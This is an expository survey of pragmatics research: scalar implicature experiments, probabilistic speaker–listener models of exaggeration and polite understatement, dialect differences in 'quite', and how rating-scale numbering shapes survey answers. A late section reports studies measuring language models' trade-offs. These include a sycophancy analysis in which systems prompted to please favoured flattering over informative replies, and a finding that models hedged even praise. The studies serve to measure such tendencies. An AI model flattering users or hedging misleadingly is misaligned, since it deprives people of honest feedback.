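*Some utterances are underinformative* (Bott and Noveck, 2004) reports four experiments in which people judged sentences such as “Some elephants are mammals”. This sentence is true if “some” is compatible with “all”, and false if “some” means “some but not all”.

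In the first experiment, 22 people did the task twice, with different instructions. When told to read “some” as “some and possibly all”, they answered correctly about 90% of the time, and their correct answers took about 0.8 seconds. When told to read it as “some but not all”, they answered correctly about 60% of the time, and their correct answers took about 1.4 seconds. The delay could have arisen because people are slower to press “false” than “true”, so Bott and Noveck reworded the task in the second experiment to make both readings call for the same response. The “not all” reading was still slower, taking nearly 6 seconds compared with about 4.

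Participants in the third experiment got no instructions about how to read “some”. About 60% of their answers were “false”, and these took 3.3 seconds on average, while the “true” answers took 2.7. In the fourth experiment, participants had limited time to respond. With 0.9 seconds, 72% said “true”, and with 3 seconds, 56% did. If people inferred “not all” automatically and had to withdraw it to reach the literal reading, time pressure should have produced more “false” answers, but it produced fewer.

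Judging odd sentences about elephants is not much like conversation, but Noveck and Sperber also describe a reading experiment. Breheny, Katsos and Williams measured how long people took to read phrases like “the class notes or the summary”. Readers took longer when the story called for interpreting “or” as “not both” than when it did not.

Noveck found in 2001 that about 87% of children aged eight and ten accepted statements like “Some giraffes have long necks”, compared with 41% of adults. In a later study by Guasti and colleagues, training seven-year-olds to give the most specific description lowered their acceptance rate from 88% to 52%, about the same as adults, but the effect was gone a week later. If the inference is a default, children have to acquire it.

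These findings count against Levinson's theory, at least if "default" means fast. They support relevance theory less strongly because, as Noveck and Sperber acknowledge, other theories could make the same prediction. It is also unclear why people need the extra time. Van Tiel and Pankratz (2021), in *Adjectival polarity and the processing of scalar inferences*, attribute it to the difficulty of checking negative information. On their view, people may infer "not all" quickly and then take longer to verify that "not all" is false of elephants.

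In *Slowdowns in scalar implicature processing*, Ronderos and Noveck (2023) found that the delay disappeared over the course of a session but came back when they introduced a second speaker halfway through. So at least some of the delay may be time spent working out what someone who says “Some cats are mammals” is trying to do. That fits the Gricean idea that listeners think about speakers. It doesn't fit the idea that listeners need the same effortful derivation for every sentence, because they should then have stayed slow.

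Kissine and De Brabanter (2023) raised a more basic doubt, that people who answer “false” may not have inferred “not all” at all. They showed people a picture of a player who had scored with all 12 balls, along with the sentence “The player scored with some balls”. Many who rejected the sentence later said that it meant “some, maybe all”. In *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures*, Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott (2026) reanalysed the data and found that in one experiment people chose the “not all” reading 35% of the time after answering “false”, but only 4% after answering “true”. They then ran three experiments without pictures, with 52, 103 and 100 participants. In each, people's answers matched their later choice of reading more often than chance would predict. Most “false” answers probably reflect the implicature, but some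 may not.

### “Some planning” and “some of them”

Linguists who treat “not all” as a default have relied heavily on their own examples. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, instead took 1,363 uses of “some” from recorded telephone conversations. She showed each one in context beside a version with “but not all” added, and asked 243 participants to rate how similar the two were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. Each sentence received at least ten ratings. If “some” already conveys “not all”, adding “but not all” should change the meaning little, and the ratings should be high.

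The average rating was 3.9, with about 45% of the ratings above the midpoint and 47% below it. “I sold some of them” scored 6.8 and “I like some country music” scored 6.9, but “That would take some planning” scored only 1.4. The ratings varied systematically with the wording. “Some of the cashews”, for example, suggests “not all” more strongly than “some cashews” does, because “of the” usually refers back to a group already under discussion. “Some of the apples are red” is therefore a rather favourable example for showing that the inference is automatic.

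The average ratings for individual sentences did not bunch around 4, as they would have if people had spread their answers across the scale at random just because it was there. Degen acknowledges, however, that some ratings may have been low because the comparison sentence made no sense. Nobody says “That would take all planning”, so “some, but not all, planning” is peculiar. This possibility weakens the case that the inference is unreliable when “all” is a real option. It does not support the claim that the word “some” itself conveys “not all”, since many ordinary uses of “some” have no competing “all”.

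How often people draw the inference also varies between scales. Van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2016), in *Scalar diversity*, tested pairs such as “intelligent” and “brilliant” by giving people a statement with the weaker word and asking whether they would conclude that the speaker was denying the stronger one. Aparicio and Ronai (2024) report that the proportion who drew the inference ranged from 4% to 100% across 43 scales.

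According to Ronai and Xiang (2022), people drew more inferences when the stronger word marked an endpoint, as “all” does. Word frequency, grammatical class and how strongly people associated the two words did not predict the rates. Later work by Westera and Boleda used a finer measure of similarity and found that the inference was rarer when the two words were closer in meaning. RSA can partly explain this. If “brilliant” is only a little more informative than “intelligent”, hearers learn little when a speaker avoids it, as with “several”. But if a modeller chooses a new cost and a new prior for each of the 43 scales, RSA will fit almost any pattern without explaining it. The costs and priors need to come from a source other than the inferences themselves.

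### A speaker who has seen only two apples

The competence assumption is easier to test, because an experimenter can control what the speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmüller did this in *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013). In one of their stories, Laura has received three letters that may contain cheques. She says how many she has looked at and adds that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants then divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of letters with cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet more on two than on three. When she had looked at only one or two, this preference disappeared.

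To model such a speaker, RSA needs a utility for someone who is unsure of the facts. Scontras and colleagues start from the idea that she wants the listener's beliefs to end up as close as possible to her own. Leaving out a term that is the same for every utterance, this gives

$$U(u) = \sum_n P_S(n) \log L_0(n \mid u) - C(u)$$

where $P_S(n)$ is the probability the speaker gives to there being $n$ red apples. If she gives any probability at all to a number that would make the utterance false, its utility is minus infinity. So she never says “all” after seeing two red apples out of two, because the third might be green.

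Suppose 1,200 speakers describe bowls of three apples, 300 for each possible number of red ones, and each has looked at two apples chosen at random. Those who saw at least one red apple say “some”. That includes 200 of the speakers whose bowl has one red apple, and all of those whose bowl has two or three. (The others say nothing, since they can't be sure that either “some” or “none” is true.) The listener knows how many apples each speaker has looked at:

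| Apples the speaker has looked at | Speakers who say “some” | Of these, bowls with three red | L1's probability that all are red |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 675 | 75 | 0.11 |
| Two | 800 | 300 | 0.375 |

If the speaker has looked at only two of the apples, the listener's probability that all of them are red is slightly higher than the 1/3 that the literal listener, L0, would assign. He learns that she saw a red apple, but he learns nothing from her not saying “all”.

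Grice's theory predicts the same contrast, and Levinson can explain it as a cancelled default. On the grammatical account, the listener can decide that a speaker who has seen only two apples is unlikely to have meant “only some”. So the experiment supports the claim that listeners take the speaker's knowledge into account, but it does not show which of these theories is right. RSA has the advantage of also predicting how much the inference should change.

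### The symmetry problem

The classic derivation has a flaw that linguists call the symmetry problem. The listener denies "all of the apples are red" because it is stronger than "some of the apples are red". But "some but not all of the apples are red" is also stronger. If he denies that sentence instead, he must conclude that all the apples are red. If he denies both, he contradicts what the speaker said. The derivation therefore works only if "all" counts as an alternative and "some but not all" does not, and the maxim of Quantity gives no reason to treat them differently.

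Horn's scales include “all” but not “some but not all” by stipulation. Fox and Katzir (2011) offer a principled reason for this difference. They generate alternatives by grammatical operations on the sentence, such as swapping one word for another. “Some” can be replaced with “all”, but “some but not all” is a longer phrase that would have to be built from scratch, so it is not an alternative.

*Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2014) allows the speaker to use either “all” or “some but not all”, but penalizes the longer phrase. A speaker who knows that only some of the apples are red needs that longer phrase to be precise, so she is more likely to settle for “some” than a speaker who knows that all of them are red and can simply say “all”. Hearing “some” is therefore still evidence for “not all”.

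How well this works depends on the cost and on what the listener wants to know. The table below shows L1's probability that all the apples are red after hearing “some”, with α = 1. In the middle column, the listener wants to know how many of the three apples are red. In the last column, he wants to know only whether they are all red, and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

| Cost of “some but not all” | How many are red? (L0: 0.33) | Are all red? (L0: 0.50) |
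|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 1.39 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Not an alternative | 0.11 | 0.25 |

In the last column, equal costs remove the inference completely. In the middle column, part of it remains because “some but not all” would leave L0 unsure whether one or two apples are red, which makes it less useful than “all”.

Bergen and colleagues suggest that with costs like these, every grammatical sentence might count as an alternative, and the high-cost ones would hardly matter. This is attractive because modellers would not have to list the alternatives themselves. But Bergen and colleagues assume only that cost rises with the number of words, and do not say how fast. Until someone measures the rate, modellers can choose one that makes the inference about as strong or as weak as they like.

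Cost alone also fails to explain some inferences. “John has the ability to finish the homework” suggests that he won't, while “John can finish the homework” does not, though the two seem to have the same literal content. L0 therefore interprets both the same way, and S1 avoids the longer sentence equally whatever she means, so L1 can infer nothing from her choice to use it.

Bergen and colleagues solve this by making the listener uncertain about the literal meanings. The listener considers the possibility that, for this speaker, the longer sentence applies only to the unusual case, and reasoning about the extra effort of saying it then favours that possibility. When the same uncertainty applies to single words, “some” can mean “some but not all” inside a longer sentence, and the model derives some of the embedded readings that the basic version cannot. This version of RSA adopts part of the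 lexicalist view and assigns probabilities to the possible meanings.

### When all the apples are probably red

The cost reply has a problem when the listener has strong expectations. Suppose L1 is 90% sure that all the apples are red and gives the remaining 10% to “some but not all”, and suppose L0 shares these priors. If the speaker can only say “some” or “all”, then hearing “some” lowers L1's probability that all are red, but only from 0.90 to 0.81.

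Suppose the speaker can also say “some but not all”, at a cost of 1.39. L0 would take “some” to mean that the apples are probably all red, so a speaker who sees that not all of them are red uses the longer phrase 71% of the time. A speaker who sees that they are all red can rely on L0's expectations, and says “some” 47% of the time. When L1 hears “some”, its probability that all are red therefore rises to 0.94, which makes “some” evidence for “all”.

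In *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022) discuss the sentence “Mary came”, which normally suggests that only Mary came. Under certain conditions, the basic RSA model predicts that speakers will use it to convey that both Mary and Peter came, which is called an anti-exhaustive reading. Cremers and colleagues tested how prior beliefs affect speakers' choices and listeners' interpretations, and found no anti-exhaustive readings.

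One solution is to give L0 equal priors, as some modellers do anyway. In the apple example, “some” would then lower the probability to 0.82. But S1 responds only to L0, so her choice of words could no longer depend on what the listener expects, whereas Cremers and colleagues found that people's choices did. The models that did best in their comparison kept RSA's trade-off between information and effort but added a separate mechanism, insensitive to priors, that can strengthen “Mary came” to “only Mary came”. This mechanism is close to the silent “only” of the grammatical account (Spector is one of its authors). This result is good evidence against the basic RSA model as a complete explanation of scalar implicature, but not against the idea that listeners use probabilities to decide which reading a speaker intended.

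### Generating the alternatives

In all these models, the modeller decides what the speaker could have said. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning*, use language models for this instead. One component of their system generates alternative utterances or interpretations, another evaluates them (for instance, whether a description is true of an object, or how complex it is), and explicit rules determine the final choice.

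In a reference game like the one with the blue square, the language model proposes descriptions of the target and checks each one against every object. If none singles out the target, it adds detail to the best ones and tries again, up to five times. The researchers also applied the approach to inferences like the one hearers draw from “has the ability to”, and to a wider range of Gricean implicatures. The systems were accurate overall and often beat simpler baselines.

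The language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at judging them, especially on formal or theoretical properties rather than intuitive ones. In the apples example, “all” and “some but not all” are easy to propose. But an RSA model also requires a value for how much more effort the longer phrase takes, and the strength of the inference depends on that value.

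## “It cost ten thousand dollars” and “it wasn't terrible”: exaggeration and politeness

The speakers modelled so far have wanted only to inform, with as little effort as possible. People also complain, flatter and spare each other's feelings, and they often say literally false things to do so. Suppose a friend says of her new electric kettle, "It cost ten thousand dollars." You conclude that it cost far less, and that she thinks she paid too much.

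The basic RSA model cannot interpret "it cost ten thousand dollars" as an exaggeration. S1 never says anything false, because L0 would take it literally and rule out what she means, so L1 must believe even an absurd price. Grice treated exaggeration as an open breach of Quality, which explains why the listener looks for another meaning but not how he finds the right one.

### The ten-thousand-dollar kettle

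Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, solved this with two changes to the model. A price now tells the listener something about the speaker's feelings as well, since people who pay a lot are often upset about it. And the speaker may want to convey only the price or only the feeling, without caring what the listener believes about the other. Her utility becomes

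$$U(u; s, a, g) = \log L_0(g(s,a) \mid u) - C(u)$$

where $s$ is the price, $a$ is whether she is upset, and $g$ is her aim, which picks out the part she wants to get across. The listener doesn't know her aim, so he infers it together with everything else:

$$L_1(s,a \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P(a \mid s) \sum_g P(g)\,S_1(u \mid s,a,g)$$

Suppose a kettle costs $50 with probability 0.99 and $10,000 with probability 0.01. At the low price 10% of buyers are upset, and at the high price 90% are. Half of all buyers want to convey the price, and half want to convey whether they are upset. They can say "fifty dollars" or "ten thousand dollars", with no penalty for either, and α = 3.

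L0 believes whatever price he hears. He gives "upset" a probability of 0.9 after "ten thousand dollars" and 0.1 after "fifty dollars", a ratio of nine to one. The model raises this ratio to the power of 3, so an upset buyer who cares only about conveying her feeling is 729 times as likely to say "ten thousand dollars" as "fifty dollars", whatever she paid. A buyer who is not upset, and wants only to convey that, says "ten thousand dollars" about once in 730 times.

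Out of 10,000 buyers, these ones say "ten thousand dollars":

| Price paid | Feeling | Buyers | Say it to convey the price | Say it to convey the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Upset | 990 | 0 | 494 |
| $50 | Not upset | 8,910 | 0 | 6 |
| $10,000 | Upset | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| $10,000 | Not upset | 10 | 5 | 0 |

That makes 595 people, of whom 500 paid $50 and 584 are upset. L1 therefore gives the $50 price a probability of 0.84 and "upset" a probability of 0.98. He is also 92% sure that the speaker was trying to convey a feeling. If he had assumed that everyone wants to convey the price, he would have been certain that the kettle cost $10,000.

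The reading depends heavily on what the listener knows about prices. If the buyer had bought a kind of watch that costs $10,000 half the time, and the other numbers stayed the same, L1 would give the literal reading a probability of 0.95. The reading also depends on how carefully the buyer chooses her words. With α = 1, a buyer who wants to show that she is not upset would still say "ten thousand dollars" one time in ten. Such buyers are so common that L1 would give "upset" a probability of only 0.54, although he would still doubt the price.

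### What people made of the price

Kao and colleagues tested a larger version of this model on kettles, watches and laptops, with ten prices from $50 to $10,001. The speaker in their model could also aim to give the price either exactly or roughly, and round numbers took less effort to say than other numbers. They included both features to explain why people take "a thousand dollars" as approximate and "one thousand and one dollars" as exact.

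In separate surveys, 30 people judged how likely each price was, and 30 others judged how likely a buyer would be to find it expensive. Their answers set the model's priors. Then 120 people read stories in which a friend asked a buyer whether something had been expensive and the buyer named a price, and they judged what the item had really cost. They were more likely to suspect exaggeration when the stated price was implausible for that item. The correlation between the model's predictions and their average answers was 0.97.

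In another experiment, 160 people learned both the true price and what the buyer had said. They thought a buyer who exaggerated was more likely to find the item too expensive than one who had paid the same and said so. Here the correlation was 0.78, which is respectable for such noisy ratings, since the ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at only 0.83.

Simpler versions of the model did worse. When the model gave the speaker no alternative aims, the listener took "a thousand dollars" for a kettle literally. When the speaker could aim only to be exact or approximate, the listener thought the kettle had cost $1,000 or $1,001. He inferred an ordinary kettle price only when the speaker might also have been conveying a feeling. Kao and colleagues fitted two numbers to people's answers: how much more effort awkward numbers take than round ones, and a correction for people's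 reluctance to use the ends of the rating scale. But the first hardly affected the overall fit, which was about as good for any ratio between 1.1 and 3.7.

One weakness of the model is that it treated all the aims as equally likely, even though the friend in the stories had asked whether the item was expensive, which invites an opinion. If an insurance clerk had asked for the purchase price, listeners should have found the exaggeration harder to recognise. An experiment that varied the question would test the inference about aims more directly.

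*(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation of the price judgments. It models a listener who ignores the speaker's motives and considers whether she is speaking literally, exaggerating, understating or rounding, each with equal probability. On the same data, this model's average error was 0.047, against 0.044 for the original. A version that skipped the reasoning about the speaker's choice of words also had an average error of 0.044. Knowing that kettles don't cost ten thousand dollars and that people exaggerate may therefore be enough to guess the price.

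But that rival doesn't include feelings, so it can't explain why people thought the exaggerating buyer was more upset. The judgments about feelings are therefore better evidence that listeners infer what a speaker is trying to convey, even though the model fits them less closely.

Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe how the same approach extends to some other figures of speech, including irony and metaphor. For example, a listener who hears "John is a shark" has to work out whether the speaker is talking about how vicious John is or how well he swims.

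### Why "it wasn't terrible" is polite

The listener learns more about the kettle buyer's feelings from her exaggeration, but politeness can leave a listener knowing less. Suppose Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. She thinks it deserves zero out of three hearts. Saying "It was terrible" would hurt him, and saying "It was amazing" would mislead him.

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020), Ann has three aims. She wants to inform Bob, to make him feel good, and to come across as someone who cares about both. The utility of an utterance is a weighted sum:

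$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log L_1(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, E[V(s) \mid u] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \log L_1(\varphi \mid u) - C(u)$$

The first term depends on how probable Bob finds the true rating $s$ after hearing her. The second is the number of hearts he now expects the poem to deserve, which stands in for how good he feels. In the third, $\varphi$ is the balance between kindness and informing that she wants to appear to have, from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only informing). The weights $\omega$ set how much each aim matters.

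The third aim requires another layer of reasoning. L0 never thinks about why anyone speaks, so Ann cannot make an impression on him. She has to consider L1, who infers both how good the poem was and what sort of speaker would say this. S2 is Yoon and colleagues' name for a speaker who reasons about L1.

Bob's beliefs in the table below are invented, but Yoon and colleagues estimated the weights for people who were trying to be both informative and kind. With two aims, the weights are 0.54 for informing and 0.46 for kindness. With all three, they are 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for appearances. The scores leave out the effort of the extra word in "wasn't".

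| Ann says | Bob's probability for zero hearts | Hearts he expects | His probability that she cares about both | Score with two aims | Score with three aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −1.64 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.93 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.23 | −1.83 |

If the speaker has only the first two aims, informing Bob and flattering him, "It wasn't terrible" ranks last because it does neither well. It makes a good impression for the same reason. A speaker who cared only about informing Bob would have said "terrible", and a flatterer would have said "amazing", so someone who says neither probably cares about both. The third aim is to give that impression, and adding it ranks "It wasn't terrible" well above the alternatives.

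Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people twelve stories like this one. Each story included what the speaker really thought and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. The participants chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". As predicted, they used "wasn't" most often when the work was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, even though they hadn't been told that she cared about appearances.

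The full model accounted for 97% of the variance in the choices, compared with 96% for a version without kindness and 92% for one without appearances. These figures are close because there were many possible replies that almost nobody chose, and any sensible model will get those right. A Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two models, separated them much better. The data were roughly 70,000 times more probable under the full model than under the one without kindness, and more than 70 billion times more probable than under the one without appearances. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when the work deserved zero hearts.

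The estimated weights are harder to interpret. When the speaker was supposed to be purely informative, the weight on appearances was 0.62, higher than in either of the other conditions. People may care about seeming honest when they deliver bad news. But the estimate comes from the same choices the model is used to explain, so it isn't independent evidence of what people cared about.

The experiment also made "wasn't terrible" look more common than it is. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) used the same stories but let 156 people and three language models write whatever they liked. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 judged the work with an adjective, as the original experiment required, and only 35 of those used negation. Speakers who choose their own words can praise one good line and suggest a change to another. The model explains well how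 people choose among eight blunt sentences, but tactful people rarely have to make that choice.

This makes Ann's verdict less useful to Bob as evidence of what she likes. "It was terrible" is easy to interpret, because she would never say that to be kind. But if she says "It was amazing", he cannot tell whether she loved the poem or wanted to cheer him up.

### "Quite difficult" in Britain and America

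If listeners correct for politeness, people from cultures with different manners might draw different conclusions from the same words. Comparing British and American English speakers is a convenient way to test this. "Quite" tends to strengthen an adjective in American English and often weakens it in British English. The word may differ in meaning between the two dialects, or listeners may expect different amounts of polite understatement.

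*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments designed to separate these explanations. They combined "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely" with seven adjectives, such as "helpful" and "boring".

In the first experiment, 23 British and 26 American participants read short dialogues and judged, for instance, how helpful Amy found Lisa's tips when she called them "very helpful". "Quite" had a weaker effect for the British participants than for the Americans, and "very" had a stronger one. Each difference was about 0.28 standard deviations. The difference for "quite" appeared only with negative adjectives, so when a British colleague calls a task "quite difficult", an American may think it is harder than she meant.

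In the second experiment, a narrator described the situation instead, so nobody in the story had a reason to be polite. Among these 39 participants, the gap for "very" closed but the gap for "quite" remained. In the third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. These ratings helped predict how people had interpreted the modifiers in general, but did not help explain the difference between the two countries.

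Machino and colleagues then fitted an RSA model whose speaker weighs informing, politeness and effort. They compared nine versions, each allowing different parts of the model to vary between Britain and America. The table shows seven. AIC and BIC both reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, but BIC penalises them more. Lower scores are better.

| What differs between the countries | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
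|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on politeness | 16 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Effort of a modifier and weight on informing | 17 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 17 | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| Meaning of "very" | 17 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| Meanings of all the modifiers | 27 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | 22,448 | 22,631 |

Machino and colleagues prefer the last version and conclude that the countries differ both in what the words mean and in how speakers weigh information against effort. AIC supports this choice. On BIC, however, the best version is the one where only the meaning of "quite" differs, and the last version ranks below the one with no differences. The evidence for a difference in meaning is therefore stronger than the evidence for the rest.

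By both scores, letting the weight on politeness differ between the countries did not improve the model, and removing politeness altogether barely affected the fit. Different politeness norms alone therefore do not explain the gap. Politeness may still play a part, however. Machino and colleagues acknowledge that the third experiment's ratings, which the model used to measure kindness, may be a poor measure of it, and that a single weight for each country hides the variety within that country.

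### Fitting the models to language models

In 2025, researchers began to use both models to study language models. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) repeated the price experiments with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The systems' estimates of what kettles cost correlated with people's at about 0.9. But the systems tended to take exaggerated prices literally, and their interpretations correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53.

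When the researchers put the systems' own estimates of prices and feelings into the RSA model, the model's interpretations correlated with people's at more than 0.9. So the systems had the relevant knowledge but were not using it. A worked example of reasoning only about likely prices helped all three systems, and helped more than an example of the whole RSA argument. All three systems are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

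In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the politeness model to measure language models' apparent priorities. They gave systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stories like the one about Ann and Bob, recorded which of the eight replies each system chose, and estimated the weights that best explained the choices.

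Systems that reasoned before answering put more emphasis on seeming informative than those that did not, scoring about 0.2 higher on $\varphi$, which runs from 0 to 1. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the systems' weights in the expected direction, and by more than they had shifted people's.

Murthy and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They guessed that a sycophant would put a high weight on appearances, aim to seem kind, and put little weight on being informative or actually being kind. The systems showed this pattern when prompted to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. Since they were following an instruction, this doesn't show that they were sycophantic by default, but it does suggest a pattern to look for in systems that haven't been told to flatter.

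The researchers also followed two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as they trained on ratings of possible answers. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Ratings that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on informing than ratings that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. But the two models still differed when they trained on the same ratings, which suggests that their earlier training mattered more than the ratings did.

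These weights are informative only to the extent that the politeness model describes the systems well. Murthy and colleagues tested it on held-out data, and its average squared error was about half that of randomly chosen weights, which are a weak baseline. They also note that the aims come from research on people and may not be the best ones for describing a language model. The weights conveniently summarize which replies a system chooses, but they don't show that it weighs three aims internally.

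Some of the differences also don't show up when the choice is limited to eight fixed replies. In the study by Zhao and Hawkins, larger language models chose "wasn't terrible" much as people do. When the models wrote their own replies, human judges preferred them to replies written by people in 66% of comparisons. But the models kept hedging even when the work was good and people would simply have praised it. A reader who assumes that hedges soften bad news could mistake this hedged praise for criticism.

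### Can RSA explain anything at all?

A critic could object that if modellers can give the speaker another aim whenever RSA fails, no behaviour could ever count against the theory. They explain false statements by adding a wish to express feelings, and vague ones by adding a wish to look good.

This is partly true of RSA as a whole. Goodman and Frank present it as a framework that generates a "spectrum of hypotheses" and accept that some aspects of language may not fit it. Although an experiment can refute a particular model with its aims and alternatives written down, it cannot easily refute the general idea that speakers choose utterances for their utility.

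Bayes factors partly answer the objection for particular models, because they penalise flexibility. Suppose one theory predicts that each person has a 90% chance of calling a bad poem "not terrible". Another has an adjustable parameter that allows any rate from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely in advance. Nine out of ten people then say it.

The second theory can be tuned to fit the result perfectly after the fact, but its flexibility counts against it unless the first theory fits poorly. Before the data were collected, the second theory gave each of the eleven possible counts, from none to ten, a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09. The first theory gave nine out of ten a probability of 0.39, so the data favour the first theory by about four to one. If only five people had said it, the first theory would have given that result a probability of 0.0015, and the data would have favoured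 the second theory by about sixty to one.

In the politeness experiment, the most flexible model scored best despite this penalty. Yoon and colleagues had also preregistered the models and the comparison, so they couldn't add an aim afterwards to improve a bad result. They had settled on the three aims after others failed in earlier experiments. But in the British and American data, the politeness term did not justify its extra complexity. Adding an aim therefore doesn't always improve a model's score, which answers the strong form of the objection.

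However, model comparison ranks only the models included in it. The original comparisons for exaggeration showed that a listener who infers the speaker's aims does better than one who doesn't, but they couldn't test him against a listener who looks for figures of speech, because nobody had built that model yet. Bayes factors also depend on which parameter values the modeller considers plausible beforehand, so a different choice can change the size of the penalty.

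A harder test is to estimate the weights in one situation and use them to predict behaviour in another. Machino and colleagues tried a version of this with dialogues and narrated stories. If the two differed only in politeness, the model fitted to the dialogues should predict the narrated stories once its politeness term was set to zero. It did clearly worse than a model fitted directly to the narrated stories. A direct fit will always have an advantage, but Machino and colleagues took the size of the gap as a sign that their politeness term was not capturing what had changed between the two situations.

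## Survey answers: how the question shapes the stated preference

Unlike Ann and the kettle buyer, who chose their own words, people answering a survey mostly choose from answers that a researcher has written. They can rarely ask what she means, because an interviewer has to keep to a script and a printed form gives them no one to ask. Bless, Strack and Schwarz, in *The Informative Functions of Research Procedures*, apply Grice's rules to this exchange. Respondents have to work out what the researcher means before they can give her an answer to interpret, and they use whatever clues they have, including some that she may have chosen without much thought.

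### The bottom rung of the ladder

In July 1988, interviewers in West Germany asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life so far (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991, *Rating Scales*). Each person saw a picture of a ladder with "not at all successful" at the bottom and "extremely successful" at the top, and picked one of its eleven rungs. The rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people, chosen at random, and from −5 to 5 for the others.

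| Rung | Numbered 0 to 10 | Numbered −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the middle | 14% | 4% |
| Middle (5 or 0) | 20% | 9% |
| Above the middle | 63% | 85% |
| Undecided | 3% | 2% |

On the ladder that started at 0, 34% of people put themselves in the middle or lower, but only 13% did on the ladder that started at −5. Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers changed what people took the bottom label, "Not at all successful", to mean. The label could describe a life without notable successes, or one full of failures. A 0 at the bottom suggests the first reading. If the bottom is −5, then 0 already means the absence of success, so −5 must mean something worse. Someone who has done all right, with no great triumphs or disasters, therefore belongs near the bottom of the first ladder and in the middle of the second.

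This is the same kind of inference as the one from "blue". Suppose half of all researchers who write "not at all successful" mean failure, and 60% of them number their scale from −5 to 5, compared with 10% of those who mean only a lack of success. A respondent who sees −5 to 5 should then be 86% sure that the label means failure (0.6 out of 0.7), and one who sees 0 to 10 should be 31% sure (0.4 out of 1.3). The experiment assigned the numbers at random, so they gave no evidence of what the researchers meant, but the respondents had no way of knowing that.

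A simpler explanation is that people dislike giving themselves a negative score in front of an interviewer. Schwarz and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubt that it is the main reason. They repeated the experiment with 101 students, who filled in anonymous questionnaires about either themselves or their parents. With both ladders converted to run from 0 to 10, the students rated their own success at 5.96 on the first and 7.38 on the second, and their parents' at 7.04 and 8.13. If vanity were the cause, changing the ladder should have affected the students' ratings of themselves more than their ratings of their parents, but the researchers found no sign that it did. The table is another reason for doubt, because people who were only avoiding minus signs could have stopped at 0. That should have made the middle rung more popular on the second ladder, but it was less than half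 as popular as on the first.

The numbers on a scale also affect how other people interpret the answers. In a third experiment, 22 students learned how a stranger had rated his satisfaction with his health, then guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed an average of 2.2 visits when he had marked −4 on a scale from −5 to 5, but 1.0 when he had marked the equivalent point, 1, on a scale from 0 to 10. With so few students, the size of the difference is uncertain, but one would expect such a difference if the numbers change the meaning of the label.

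Schwarz and colleagues advise researchers to choose rating-scale numbers that fit the question. A scale for how much of something a person has should start at zero. A scale with two opposed ends, such as cutting and increasing defence spending, would be clearer from −3 to 3 than from 1 to 7.

### Love life first, or life as a whole?

Earlier questions can also change how people interpret a later one. If a friend asks how the dessert was and then how the dinner was, you will probably tell her about the rest of the dinner. You have already told her about the dessert, and repeating it would violate the maxim of Quantity.

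Strack, Schwarz and their colleagues thought something similar happens when a survey asks about a person's love life and then about life in general. On their account, the first question brings the relationship to mind, so it counts for more in the second answer. But if the interviewer announces the two questions together, the respondent treats them as parts of one conversation and takes "your life as a whole" to mean his life apart from the relationship. In *Judgment in a Social Context*, Schwarz (1993) describes this as avoiding redundancy.

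For example, two invented people, Carla and Dan, could each work out an overall rating by averaging their ratings for relationship, work and health. Carla rates these 9, 4 and 5, while Dan rates them 2, 7 and 6.

| What happens to the relationship | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| It counts the same as work and health | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| It counts double, because a question has just brought it to mind | 6.75 | 4.25 |
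| It drops out, because they have already reported it | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Asking about the relationship first widens the gap between Dan and the other respondent, and announcing the questions together makes Dan look like the happier of the two, even though neither has changed their mind.

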